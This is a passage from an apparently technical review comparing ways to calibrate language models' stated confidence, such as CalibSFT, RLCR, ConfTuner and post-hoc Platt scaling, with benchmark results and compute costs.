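Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. It lowered Llama's accuracy on StrategyQA from 71.1% to 66.8%, though accuracy rose on some other tests. Calibration depended on the training questions. Llama's expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.041 after training on that dataset and 0.231 after training on school mathematics.

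A team without access to a model's weights can train a second model to rate the first one's answers. A Llama model trained this way rated GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and raised AUROC from 0.595 to 0.628.

CalibSFT, the method in *On the Pitfalls*, prepares a model for reinforcement learning by teaching it to use the whole confidence scale. The researchers sampled 50 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 36,915 mathematics questions. The training target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%.

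Most of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers selected the same number of examples for each target, 34,900 in all. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these answers, but learns to reason only from the correct ones. The table compares this training with RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and subtracts the Brier score. Each entry is an average over eight mathematics benchmarks or eight other benchmarks.

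| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. The combination did best on every measure in the table. Its better ranking also let the system answer more questions under a certificate like Shen's. At a 10% error limit on mathematics, the share of questions answered rose from 31.4% with RLCR alone to 62.6%. At a 20% limit on the other tasks, it rose from zero to 20.3%.

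Even after training, the model's stated confidence still needed correction for each benchmark. If the best model had given its overall accuracy on a benchmark as its confidence for every question, its Brier score across the eight other benchmarks would have averaged about 0.206, better than the 0.232 it achieved. Calculating that accuracy requires outcomes from each benchmark, but so does fitting a correction map.

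CalibSFT also takes far more computation than fitting a map. Sampling the answers took about 147 GPU-hours, fine-tuning 9, and reinforcement learning another 122. A version with ten answers per question cut the sampling to about 32 GPU-hours. The sampled answers can be reused in other training runs on the same model, but the method needs questions that software can grade. Platt scaling needs tens or hundreds of outcomes and runs almost instantly on an ordinary computer.

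Neither ConfTuner nor CalibSFT was compared with a map fitted to the same outcomes. Shen's results show that existing calibration methods can be used directly on stated confidence, although Li and colleagues wrote that they cannot. The missing comparison matters most for ConfTuner's calibration gains, since 2,000 outcomes are more than enough for Platt scaling. Platt scaling could not achieve ConfTuner's gains in AUROC.

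Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing correction maps against interventions on the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.008 to 0.036 in four tests, while the better of two interventions had 0.018 to 0.103. The interventions changed the model's internal activity without retraining it, so the result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning.

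*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression after both ordinary and calibration-aware reinforcement learning. After correction, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with calibration-aware training in 9 of 12 comparisons across three models, two test sets and both correction methods. The average ECE was 0.056, compared with 0.074 for ordinary training, so calibration-aware training usually still helped a little after correction.

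In the closest test for stated confidence, Nikas and colleagues combined their four maps with fine-tuning, activation steering, and their own method, DART. They concluded that the gains do not consistently add up. This is presumably because a map alone would remove much of the error that the other methods remove.

A correction map is the sensible first step. Training the model is worthwhile when corrected confidence still ranks answers too poorly for the decisions that depend on it, and the team has access to the weights and enough gradable questions. The trained model then needs a new map, because the old one was fitted to the confidence it stated before training.
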